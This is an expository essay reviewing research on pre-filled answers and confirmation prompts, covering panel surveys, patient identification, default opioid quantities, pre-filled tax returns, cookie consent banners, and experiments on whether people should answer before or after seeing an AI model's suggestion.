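A designer who decides to show a stored answer still has to choose what to ask about it. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, tested the wording in three studies, two of which used face-to-face interviews from the Innovation Panel. In 2010, interviewers reminded 1,299 people of their earlier answers about their health, working hours and whether their job was permanent, then asked either "Is this still the case?" or "Has this changed?" The 2014 study, with 474 people, covered 13 questions and added balanced wordings, such as "Is this still the case or has it changed?"

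The third study, a German telephone survey, reinterviewed 1,325 people about a year after their first interview. Jäckle and Eckman randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, including a fresh question with no reminder. The table gives their results as odds, meaning the chance that someone reports a change divided by the chance that they don't.

| What the interviewer asked in the German survey | Odds of reporting a change, relative to "Is this still the case?" |
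|---|---|
| Reminder, then "Is this still the case?" | 1.00 |
| Reminder, then "Has this changed?" | 0.81 |
| Reminder, then "Is this still the case or has it changed?" | 0.85 (not a statistically significant difference) |
| Reminder, then the original question again | 1.27 |
| The original question with no reminder | 1.84 |

The fresh question produced the most reports of change. Repeating the original question after a reminder produced fewer, but still more than the other reminders did, perhaps because people had heard their old answer but still had to give a new one.

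To find out which reports were true, Jäckle and Eckman linked 96% of the German respondents to government records. They checked reports of two unemployment benefits and of full-time, part-time and low-paid "mini-job" employment. In 85.4% of cases, the survey answers matched the records on whether something had changed. No wording was significantly more accurate than the others, and the fresh question was as accurate as the reminders. Some mismatches were not the respondents' mistakes, because the employment records leave out civil servants and the self-employed.

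The wordings did differ when Jäckle and Eckman looked separately at each kind of history:

- **The person was never in the category.** With every wording, 94% to 95% of reports were right for both years.
- **The person was in the category both years.** More than 70% of reports were right with every wording, but "Is this still the case?" and "Has this changed?" did better than the fresh question. Without a reminder, people more often failed to mention a benefit or job that had continued.
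- **The person entered or left the category.** People missed many of these changes whatever the interviewer asked. The differences between wordings were not significant.

Reminders therefore had an advantage only when a situation had continued. That result is somewhat fragile because it was the only significant one of four tests (p = 0.033), but it agrees with earlier findings that people forget continuing benefits. The tests found no significant difference for real changes, but this is also weak evidence. Only about 540 of roughly 5,600 cases involved a real change, so each wording had about 55 people entering a category and 55 leaving one. Reminders could have hidden noticeably more real changes than fresh questions did without the test detecting it.

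Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is this still the case?" because of a problem in the British studies, not because the records showed it to be more accurate than "Has this changed?" Some people said that something had changed, then repeated the old answer when the interviewer asked for the new one. This happened most often with "Has this changed?" In 2010, the odds of reporting a change were almost three times as high with that wording as with "Is this still the case?", but only 1.5 times as high after the follow-up question.

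### Did people just say yes?

The British results look like acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. It would lead people to under-report changes when asked "Is this still the case?" and over-report them when asked "Has this changed?" In the German results, however, people reported slightly fewer changes when asked whether something had changed, which acquiescence can't explain.

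If people were saying yes without thinking, the gap between the two wordings should have been wider among those most likely to do so. To check this, Jäckle and Eckman tested respondents' memory, asked trick questions with tempting wrong answers, and recorded whether respondents were doing other things during the phone call. They also measured how agreeable respondents were and whether they agreed with contradictory statements elsewhere in the survey. None of these measures showed the expected pattern. The only significant result was in the opposite direction, with a wider gap among people with better working memory.

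They also considered whether respondents deliberately reported no change to skip follow-up questions, which busy people had a reason to do. In the German survey, though, busy people reported more change than others. This evidence counts against yes-saying as the main explanation but can't rule it out, because these are all rough measures of how someone behaves on a particular question.

The British pattern may have innocent explanations. Someone who lost one full-time job and found another may say that her situation has changed, although the survey still counts her as employed full-time. Interviewers may also have typed "yes" to mean "yes, still the same". Al Baghal could narrow down the explanations because some members of the Innovation Panel answered online. In face-to-face interviews, people initially reported a change in 19.9% of answers to "Has this changed?" and 9.1% of answers to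 "Is this still the same?" Online, the figures were 6.8% and 6.4%.

Al Baghal thinks some people may have been agreeing because an interviewer was present. He found that answers varied more between respondents than between interviewers, which makes it less likely that interviewer mistakes explain most of the difference. His data include the 2010 experiment that Jäckle and Eckman also analysed, so the two papers are partly based on the same interviews. The online result is probably more relevant to a prompt on a screen.

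### Evidence that reminders can do harm

Other researchers are more worried. Jäckle and Eckman cite laboratory studies by Frederick Conrad, Lance Rips and Scott Fricker, published in 2003 and 2009, as evidence that reminders may reduce false change by increasing false stability. Fewer people would invent a change, but some people with a real change would stop reporting it. Eggs and Jäckle also cite the 2009 paper for the concern that people will confirm an old mistake and carry it into every later interview.

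Income is a harder case than employment because people may not know the exact figure. Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, tested proactive and reactive questions about income in a four-round Dutch panel. They used a statistical model to separate real changes in income from reporting errors, and concluded that proactive questions carried some risk of making the data worse, while reactive questions did not. According to Al Baghal, the errors of people who had heard their old answer were more strongly correlated from one interview to the next. This would happen if people accepted last year's wrong figure instead of working out a new one.

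Interviewers can make matters worse by changing the question, whereas software presents it as its designers wrote it. Joanne Pascale and Alice McGee listened to recordings from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing for a 2008 paper and found, as Jäckle and Eckman report, that interviewers often turned the proactive question into a statement. "Are you still working at the bakery?" might become "And you're still at the bakery", which a polite person will leave uncorrected. *When change matters*, a study of the British Household Panel, found that interviewers were more likely to depart from the script when people's circumstances had changed, which is when the old answer is wrong.

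*Let Me Tell You What You Told Me* (Ridolfo and Edgar, 2015) describes how Pascale and McGee also found the opposite problem. Some people rejected their own earlier answer because the interviewer put it in different words, such as "dementia" where they had said "memory impairment". People can therefore say "no" to a correct stored value if they don't recognise it. Pascale and McGee recommend repeating people's own words.

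The clearest recent evidence of people agreeing with a suggestion comes from interviews that test draft questionnaires. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) analysed 67 such interviews from Chicago in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. After each survey question, the interviewer asked how the person had understood it. One question, for example, was about the importance of judging people by their own actions and not their family's. The interviewer suggested an unlikely interpretation to 41 people by asking "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?", and asked the other 26 who they had pictured doing the judging.

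Of the people who heard the suggestion, 38.6% accepted it as their only interpretation, while 9.6% of those who got the open question volunteered that interpretation alone. Including people who gave the unlikely interpretation together with another one raises the rates to 45.2% and 22.8%. When the interviewer made a suggestion, people without a bachelor's degree accepted it 53% of the time, compared with 31% of those with one. Education made little difference with open questions.

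This seems to contradict Jäckle and Eckman, who found no sign of automatic agreement. The most likely reason for the difference is that the people in Chicago had much less to check the suggestion against. A person knows whether she is married, but may have only a vague idea of whom she pictured while answering a question a moment ago. The German benefit recipients fit this pattern, since they accepted more false statements when their histories were harder to remember. The explanation is tentative because Conrad and colleagues couldn't observe what people had been thinking, and some may have recognised an interpretation they wouldn't have thought to mention.

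### Asking first and checking afterwards

Reactive questions avoid much of this risk because the person answers before hearing the old value. They can still catch things the person forgot. The Canadian survey names the payment that people were expected to report and asks, "Did we miss it?" Lynn and colleagues cite a test of this approach for unemployment insurance, in which researchers checked the answers against tax files. People still failed to report some payments, but hardly anyone reported a payment they hadn't received. In their own experiment, Lynn and colleagues found few differences between the proactive and reactive forms.

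For the dog owner in the earlier example, a reactive prompt would start with "Which address should this go to?" If she typed "21 Mill Lane", the assistant could reply that her last order went to number 12 and ask whether she had moved. This would catch a typing error, but it wouldn't catch an old address typed out of habit, because that would match the stored one.

A mismatch also shows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and people may pick the easier way to resolve it. Ridolfo and Edgar describe a 1997 study by Stanley and Safir of American cattle inventories, in which ranchers whose new figures didn't fit the previous quarter's were more likely to revise the old figure than to rework the new one. Users may do the same if an assistant lets them settle a discrepancy with one click.

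Reactive checks also take longer, because they add a question whenever the answers differ, and people may feel that the interviewer doubts them. The Canadian wage check limits these added questions by ignoring increases of up to 10%. Another option is to keep the proactive question but remove the incentive to agree with it. According to Ridolfo and Edgar, Adriaan Hoogendoorn found in 2004 that people took fewer shortcuts when reporting "no change" didn't spare them any further questions.

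### How the average can improve while most wrong answers survive

In the research on accidents, nearly two-thirds of people let a false statement stand, but the research on accuracy finds that reminders often leave the data as good as before or better. Both findings can be true if most stored answers are still right, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they receive a benefit, and the true answer has changed for 100 of them since last year. If 10% answer a fresh question wrongly, there are 100 errors. With a reminder of last year's answer, only 2% of the 900 people whose situation is unchanged answer wrongly, because the old answer helps them remember, so they make 18 errors. If 64% of the 100 whose answer changed leave the old answer uncorrected, as in the German accident, they add 64 errors. The total is 82, so the reminder reduces errors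 even though most of the outdated answers go uncorrected.

The fresh question also overstates the amount of change, while the reminder understates it. In this example there are 100 real changes. The fresh question yields 180 reported changes, of which 90 are real, and the reminder yields 54, of which 36 are real. Either method would badly mislead an economist counting the changes.

The 64% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary reminders. In both accidents, the survey gave people a false account of what they had said at the last interview. An ordinary reminder gives a true account, so the person only has to say whether her situation has changed since, without telling the interviewer that the records are wrong. An outdated delivery address is like an ordinary reminder because the user did once enter it. The one-third correction rate used in the earlier calculations may therefore be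 too low for addresses, though nobody in these studies measured that directly.

Reminders help most with job descriptions and lists of similar-sounding benefits, where the same person can easily give different answers in different years. Most people can state their address reliably, so showing them a stored one prevents fewer mistakes and mainly saves typing.

### Why approving an action is different

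A stored answer is useful because it is a good guess at the current answer. Someone who was married last year is probably married now. An agent's proposal to delete a folder has no such history, since it may be the first proposal to delete that folder. The main reason reminders improve survey data therefore doesn't apply to approval prompts, unless the action repeats one the user has already checked.

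Approvals also lack an obvious fresh question to compare them with. A survey can ask "Are you married?" without showing last year's answer. A user could say what she wants an agent to achieve before seeing its plan, but she usually can't write the command herself. The Chicago interviews suggest that people agree more readily when they have little of their own to check a suggestion against, as is often the case for reviewers of technical commands.

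Panel surveys also differ from approval requests in stakes and pace. A survey respondent loses nothing by giving a wrong answer, so she might take more care over an action that could cost her money. But she hears her old answers only about once a year, so these studies can't show what happens to her attention when similar requests arrive many times a day.

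## Pre-filled values in hospitals, tax returns and consent forms

Patients, doctors and taxpayers have more at stake than survey respondents, but some still accept whatever is already filled in on a chart, order form or tax return, for very different reasons. A frightened patient may not take in the question, while a taxpayer may notice an error in their favor and decide to keep the money.

### "What is your name?" and "Are you Mr Jones?"

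The safety guidance for hospital staff is to ask patients "What is your name?" rather than "Are you Mr Jones?" *Check the Wristband* (Rosenthal, 2003) illustrates why with a case that a nurse reported to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

A 28-year-old woman was waiting for day surgery. A nurse came to collect a different patient, whose chart someone had left beside the woman. The nurse picked up the chart and read out the name, and the woman confirmed it. She also confirmed other details, including the type of operation. She was already on the operating table when a nurse anaesthetist checked her wristband and discovered the mistake. She was not harmed.

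The nurse later guessed that the woman had been too anxious to hear much of what anyone said to her. Unlike the survey respondents with complicated benefit histories, the woman certainly knew the right answer, but knowing it only helps people who compare it with what they hear.

A "yes" to "Are you Mr Jones?" sounds the same whether it comes from Mr Jones, from a man who misheard, or from a man who assumes the nurse must be right. If the patient has to say his name, the nurse can compare it with the wristband and the chart. A patient who isn't following will probably give an answer that doesn't fit, or no answer, and the nurse can then see that something is wrong. Rosenthal thinks an open question could have ended the confusion in the AHRQ case, or at least alerted the nurse to the woman's anxiety.

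A wrong name can go unnoticed when no one asks the patient a question. In a sample conversation from *Mistaken Identity* (Hall, 2008), a doctor says "Good morning, Mrs. Jones" and explains that he has come to examine her, and the patient replies "Okay". In Hall's improved version, the doctor asks for her name and date of birth while reading her wristband.

Hall also recalls a doctor who questioned a newly admitted man about an amphetamine addiction. The man denied it, the doctor pressed harder, and the man eventually admitted to using several illegal drugs. The patient in the next bed then said that he was probably the one the doctor was looking for.

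The man in that exchange seems to have given way to a doctor who was sure of his facts, so anxiety doesn't explain it very well. *A qualitative exploration of patient safety in a hospital setting in Spain*, an interview study, suggests a quieter form of deference. One patient said she would object if staff called her by the wrong name, but that when they use your name and describe what's wrong with you, "it's because they know who you are". She was treating the details as proof that the staff had already checked, which would make her own check seem unnecessary.

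The rule about open questions rests mainly on case reports like these and the reasoning behind them. There doesn't appear to be a published experiment comparing how many mix-ups occur with each type of question. Rosenthal calls misidentification one of the least studied of the important medical errors, and the two articles she cites for open questions are about patients who struggle to understand health information. In *Quality indicators of colonoscopy care*, another interview study, one nurse defends the practice because calling out a name and asking for it "are two different things". She is probably right, but this is only her professional opinion.

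Serious mix-ups are rare, which may partly explain the gap. Rosenthal puts the chance of receiving blood intended for someone else at roughly 1 in 20,000. A trial would need nearly a million transfusions in each group to detect a halving of that rate by the usual statistical standards. Researchers could still learn something from a much smaller experiment in which staff read patients a slightly wrong date of birth in the waiting room, where a wrong answer would have no consequences, and count how many correct it.

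Better questions would also prevent only some mix-ups. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes surgeons who removed a healthy kidney from a man with the same name as their intended patient. He could have answered "What is your name?" correctly without revealing the mistake, so staff should also ask for a second identifier, such as a date of birth. In another case, the patient was in cardiac arrest and could not answer questions, and staff let the patient die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

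A wristband helps in both situations because it doesn't depend on the patient's attention. However, Rosenthal cites a 1991 survey of 712 hospitals that found errors in 5.5% of wristbands. About half of those errors were missing bands, and only 0.5% involved a band with another patient's details, so a wristband will seldom match the wrong chart.

The patients in these cases had nothing to gain by agreeing, so the remaining explanations are inattention and deference. Readers can rarely tell which it was from a case report.

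### Default quantities in electronic prescriptions

The quantity already filled in on an order form may change how much of a painkiller a doctor prescribes. Usually a range of quantities is reasonable, so the pre-filled number isn't simply right or wrong the way a name is.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of default quantities for opioid prescriptions at 36 primary care clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. At half of the sites, every new prescription for a common opioid painkiller was pre-filled with 10 tablets. The other sites kept their existing settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. Doctors at all the sites could change the number. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

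At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. The share also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, so much of the increase would have happened without the new default. After adjusting for this trend and for differences between patients and prescribers, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). The default also reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets.

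The default changed about one prescription in 13. Nearly half of the prescriptions at those sites were still for more than 10 tablets, so doctors often overrode the default.

Lower quantities could have left patients in pain, but the trial found no significant increase in repeat prescriptions, emergency visits or hospital stays over the next 30 days. In an exploratory analysis, however, the new default increased repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more among patients who received the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, than among patients on other opioids. For emergency visits, the difference was 1.7 points. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients on the more tightly controlled opioids.

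A blank quantity field would be the equivalent of a fresh question, but the evidence on it is weaker. Bachhuber and colleagues report that two earlier studies of removing the default had mixed results. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that prescribing fell in the four months after an emergency department removed the default for its most commonly prescribed opioid, compared with the four months before. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, used the same kind of comparison to study the removal of a 20-tablet default.

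Before-and-after studies can overstate an effect because prescribing habits were changing anyway. In the Bronx trial, a simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at 15.8 points, about twice the adjusted estimate. The apparent benefit of a blank field could be inflated in the same way.

Many of the Bronx doctors who left the 10 in place were probably indifferent. If anything from 10 to 15 tablets would do, there is no reason to retype the number. Some may have deferred to it as the hospital's advice, and the trial can't distinguish deference from indifference. But doctors overrode the number often, so it is unlikely that most of them failed to see it.

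### Tax returns with the wrong income filled in

Tax authorities in many countries fill in part of a return with information from employers and banks. Because mistakes in these figures can favour either the taxpayer or the state, researchers can use them to distinguish failing to notice a mistake from being willing to profit from it. Someone who keeps an income figure that is too low may be careless or dishonest, but someone who keeps one that is too high, and pays tax she doesn't owe, has no financial motive for doing so.

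*Does Using Behavioural Prompts in Pre-Populated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2015) reports an online experiment with 559 British taxpayers. Each participant received an imaginary self-employed person's accounts and filed that person's tax return. Participants kept what was left after tax, converted at 50 pence per 1,000 units of the experiment's currency. Tax was 40%, the chance of an audit was never more than 10%, and the fine was half the unpaid tax, so cheating paid on average.

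The true self-employment income was 52,300 units, made up of two payments. Some participants saw a blank field, and others saw a pre-filled figure that either was correct, left out one payment or counted one payment twice.

| Income shown on the form | Participants who kept that figure | Participants who declared the true income |
|---|---|---|
| None (blank field) | Not applicable | 78% |
| 52,300 (correct) | All but one | All but one |
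| 25,200 (too low) | About a third | Just over half |
| 25,200, locked until the participant ticked a box | Almost half | About 10 percentage points fewer than without the lock |
| 77,500 (too high) | 40% | A little under half |

Keeping the low figure saved a participant about £5 in tax, and keeping the high one cost about the same. Participants did not keep the low figure much more often than the high one, as we would expect if greed were the main reason for leaving a wrong value alone. So a good part of what looks like evasion in the low group may come from the same inattention, or the same reluctance to contradict the tax authority, that made others overpay.

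Some participants did notice the error and tried to profit from it. About 15% of those who saw the low figure replaced it with a higher one that was still below the correct amount. It's hard to explain that as a failure to check the figure, although someone who mistakenly typed in only the missing payment of 27,100 would be in the same group.

The lock didn't change what participants stood to gain, but it raised the share who kept the low figure from about a third to almost half. Participants had to tick a box before they could edit the figure and tick it again to confirm the new one. Some may have been avoiding the extra clicks, and others may have taken the lock as a sign that the figure was official. Either way, a designer who wants people to correct mistakes should not add steps to making a correction.

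Fonseca and Grimshaw also tried a message saying that most people in this position declare more than 40,000 and that lower figures are more likely to lead to an audit. The message made no difference to how many people declared the right income when it was always on the screen, but it raised the share of correct entries by 20 percentage points when it appeared only after someone had entered less than 40,000.

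The paper takes the failure of the permanent message as evidence that people knew what they were doing, since they had to tick a box to proceed and did so anyway. That inference seems too strong, because people can tick a box without reading the text next to it, and a message that responds to what they just typed is much harder to miss. The successful version also combined a reminder with a threat, so it doesn't show whether people had overlooked the error or were afraid of an audit. A neutral message, such as "You received two payments and this form lists one", would have been a better test.

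Wilco van Dijk and his colleagues asked some participants to confirm the accuracy of each amount they reported, according to NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, a summary from a Dutch research institute. This made returns more accurate only when the pre-filled amounts overstated what people owed. That is what one would expect if the request made people look again and they corrected errors that made them overpay but left errors that made them underpay.

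Other results are less consistent. Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, found that people were more honest with a correctly pre-filled return than with a blank one. When the pre-filled income was too low, they were about as honest as with a blank return, whereas Fonseca and Grimshaw found that a low figure lowered compliance. When the income was too high, they complied as well as with a correct figure, whereas Van Dijk's participants did worse with overstated amounts than with blank forms.

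Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as compliance. A tax authority worried about evasion has no complaint against someone who pays too much. Fonseca and Grimshaw's main comparison excludes everyone who over-declared, and it found that the high pre-filled figure did no significant harm. But 35 of the 83 people who saw that figure over-declared, and they are the most important group for judging whether people check what they confirm.

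Participants declared the wrong income 22% of the time when the field was blank, changed a correct pre-filled value to a wrong one about 2% of the time, and corrected a value that was too low about half the time. By a rough use of the break-even formula, pre-filling produces fewer wrong answers as long as fewer than about 40% of the pre-filled values are wrong. This threshold is far above the 3% in the earlier example, mainly because so many people got the blank field wrong. Some of them were surely lying, and a correct figure from the tax authority prevents lies as well as typing mistakes. But the formula counts errors, not money, and a missing payment can cost more than a small evasion.

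Experiments like these have to use imaginary incomes, because a real tax authority could hardly put wrong figures on people's returns as a test. But in the mid-1990s Finland introduced partly pre-filled returns for only some taxpayers, which let researchers compare real taxpayers with and without them. Kotakorpi and Laamanen explain that people who received a pre-filled return had to send back a final return only if something was wrong or missing.

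*Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance* reports that taxpayers given pre-filled returns claimed more of the deductions already on the form, but fewer of the others. They also reported less of the income they had to enter themselves. Self-interest could explain the unreported income, but not the unclaimed deductions, which would have lowered their tax. A simpler explanation is that people treated the form as finished. Someone may carefully check the values on a pre-filled form and still never ask what is missing.

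### Cookie banners and the pre-ticked box

A cookie banner asks for permission to store small files that let a website recognise and track its visitors. People's choices here have no correct answer, so researchers can't calculate a correction rate. They can instead change the banner and see how easily people's choices change.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested consent banners with 563 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. The extension showed its own banners in one of six designs, chosen at random, and passed each choice on to the website where technically possible. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

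The baseline banner offered "accept all", "reject all" and a settings menu without favouring tracking or privacy. Users could also close it with an X in the corner.

| Response to the baseline banner | On assigned websites | In participants' own browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 65% | 61% |
| Rejected all cookies | 24% | 14% |
| Closed the banner without choosing | 8% | 22% |

People were almost three times as likely to dismiss the banner when they were busy with something of their own. In the United States, closing a banner normally leaves tracking on. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants what closing it did, 52.2% said it rejected cookies and only 21.7% said it accepted them. (A later part of the paper assigns these percentages to the opposite beliefs, so they may be reversed here.) If most people do believe that closing the banner rejects cookies, many of them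 are allowing tracking they think they have refused.

Colours and button order changed choices by only a few percentage points. Adding clicks by moving "reject all" into the settings menu had a much larger effect, cutting rejections by 17.8 points on the assigned websites and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing.

When the reverse design put "accept all" in the menu, acceptance in ordinary browsing fell by 43 percentage points, and dismissals rose by 30 points to about half of all responses. Most people who would normally have accepted cookies didn't think doing so was worth another click. For them, "accept all" was mainly the quickest way to get rid of the banner, so their usual acceptance looks more like indifference than agreement.

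That isn't true of everyone. Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 18% of users strongly dislike tracking. They also found that differences between people explained far more of the variation in acceptance than differences between websites did. Someone who quickly rejects every banner may be applying a decision she made years ago.

It makes little sense to keep asking people if they mostly give the same answer everywhere. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each baseline banner during their own browsing. At that rate, a banner on every site would take up about $4 worth of the average user's time a week. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser, which would work as a standing rule, would leave people $3.70 a week better off than the best banner. Based on their calculations, they favour a banner that shows all the options and treats closing it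 as acceptance for websites that must ask separately, because most people accept when the choice is plain.

EU law treats inaction differently. The leading case is *Planet49*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in October 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page included a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies to track the participant's browsing for advertising. Anyone who objected had to untick it. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether leaving the box ticked counted as consent.

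The Court held that a pre-ticked box did not count as consent. EU law defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes, and the Court concluded that this requires active behaviour. It added that nobody can tell from an unchanged tick whether the user agreed, because she may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count either, because consent has to be specific to the use of the data. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law since 2018, explicitly excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent.

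The Court didn't need to decide why people leave boxes ticked, because the tick looks the same afterwards whether the user was distracted, trusted the company or didn't care. The banner experiment supports that reasoning, since many people who closed a banner seem to have intended the opposite of the choice the website recorded.

However, requiring an action doesn't guarantee attention. A person who clicks "accept all" to clear the screen has acted, even if she read nothing. The rule also works against people who would have agreed but didn't bother to click, which is why Farronato and colleagues find that treating a dismissal as refusal serves the average user slightly worse. Their calculation estimates which default suits most people, so it can't settle the Court's question of whether a particular person had agreed.

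## Experiments on answering before or after seeing a machine's suggestion

When an AI model supplies the pre-filled value, asking a fresh question means having people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Researchers have tested this with people who diagnose patients, label data and make other decisions with a model's help. Unlike a saved address, a model's answer is often better than the one the person would have given alone, so following it can be sensible even if it sometimes leads to a mistake.

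### Three experimental designs

In a suggestion-first experiment, people see the model's answer and then give their own. If the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, they can measure how often people accept the wrong ones. But some people would have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so the acceptance rate alone overstates the harm the suggestions cause.

A control group answers the same questions without seeing suggestions. The benefit of the advice is how many more questions the assisted group answers correctly than the control group when the model is right. The harm from overreliance, the tendency to follow a model even when it is wrong, is how many more mistakes the assisted group makes on the questions the model gets wrong.

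In an own-answer-first experiment, each person answers, sees the suggestion and then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system and describes it as a classic framework in research on AI-assisted decisions. Researchers can compare the two answers to see how the suggestion affected each person. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right suggestion has benefited from it. People rely on the suggestion too much when they give up a right answer for a wrong one, and too little when they keep a wrong answer even though the suggestion is right.

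One weakness of this design is that people consider each question twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after getting a model's help, all on one day. A control group that answered twice without any suggestion would show how much a second look alone improves answers.

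### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. They showed 199 participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

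Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three cognitive forcing versions made people click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
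|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient on those meals | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell slightly on meals where the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. Some people apparently ignored good advice or never asked to see it.

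Only one of the three forcing versions made people answer first. The versions didn't differ significantly from one another, and the figures above combine all three, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups got much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the benefit differed mainly on the harder task.

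Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The people who enjoy thinking also trusted the forcing versions less and were less keen to use them, although they had benefited more. The other group's ratings didn't change significantly.

### How a suggestion can raise accuracy and multiply shared errors

The experiment's averages show that a suggestion can help people overall and still lead many of them into the same mistake. Suppose 100 people each judge 12 meals, and the AI is wrong about three of the meals. At those averages, they choose the right ingredient in 504 of their 1,200 answers (42%) without the AI, and in 672 (56%) if they see its suggestion immediately.

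On the three meals where the AI is wrong, however, the unassisted people get 147 of 300 answers right and the assisted people get 24. Of the assisted people's 276 wrong answers, 192 are the same as the AI's.

This matters if a second person is supposed to catch the first one's errors. On a typical meal where the AI is wrong, 64 of the 100 assisted people choose its wrong ingredient and only 8 choose the right one, so a vote would confirm the error. Of the unassisted people, 49 choose the right ingredient, which would win the vote unless nearly all of the other 51 picked the same wrong ingredient from a list of about ten.

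### Diagnoses with right and wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong suggestions, and experience protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives results from the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS report describes. The 27 radiologists first saw 10 correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

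The suggestions were simulated, but similar problems occur with a real language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

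Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those, on average. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have working alone.

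In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Specialists may therefore gain little from a suggestion but still be misled by a wrong one.

### Does it help doctors to answer first?

When people answer before seeing a machine's suggestion, a study can count how often they then switch from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often from right to wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Each doctor corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. The doctors also sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

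In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see advice from a customised version of GPT-4 from the start or to write down their own assessment first. Each doctor worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

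Neither difference was statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the average time for answering first rose to 723 seconds and the difference in time became significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

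This is evidence against a general rule that people should always answer first, but the experiment wasn't a good test of whether doing so protects them from wrong advice. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the model scored well above the doctors' initial 75%, so following it was usually a good idea. Even so, in the own-answer-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors saw the advice, while they rose in 36%.

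The model's answers weren't independent either. Doctors in the own-answer-first group pasted their assessments into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to analyse the case by itself first. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the doctor's answers weren't in the chat. A system could avoid this by storing the model's answer before sending the model the doctor's answer, then showing both together.

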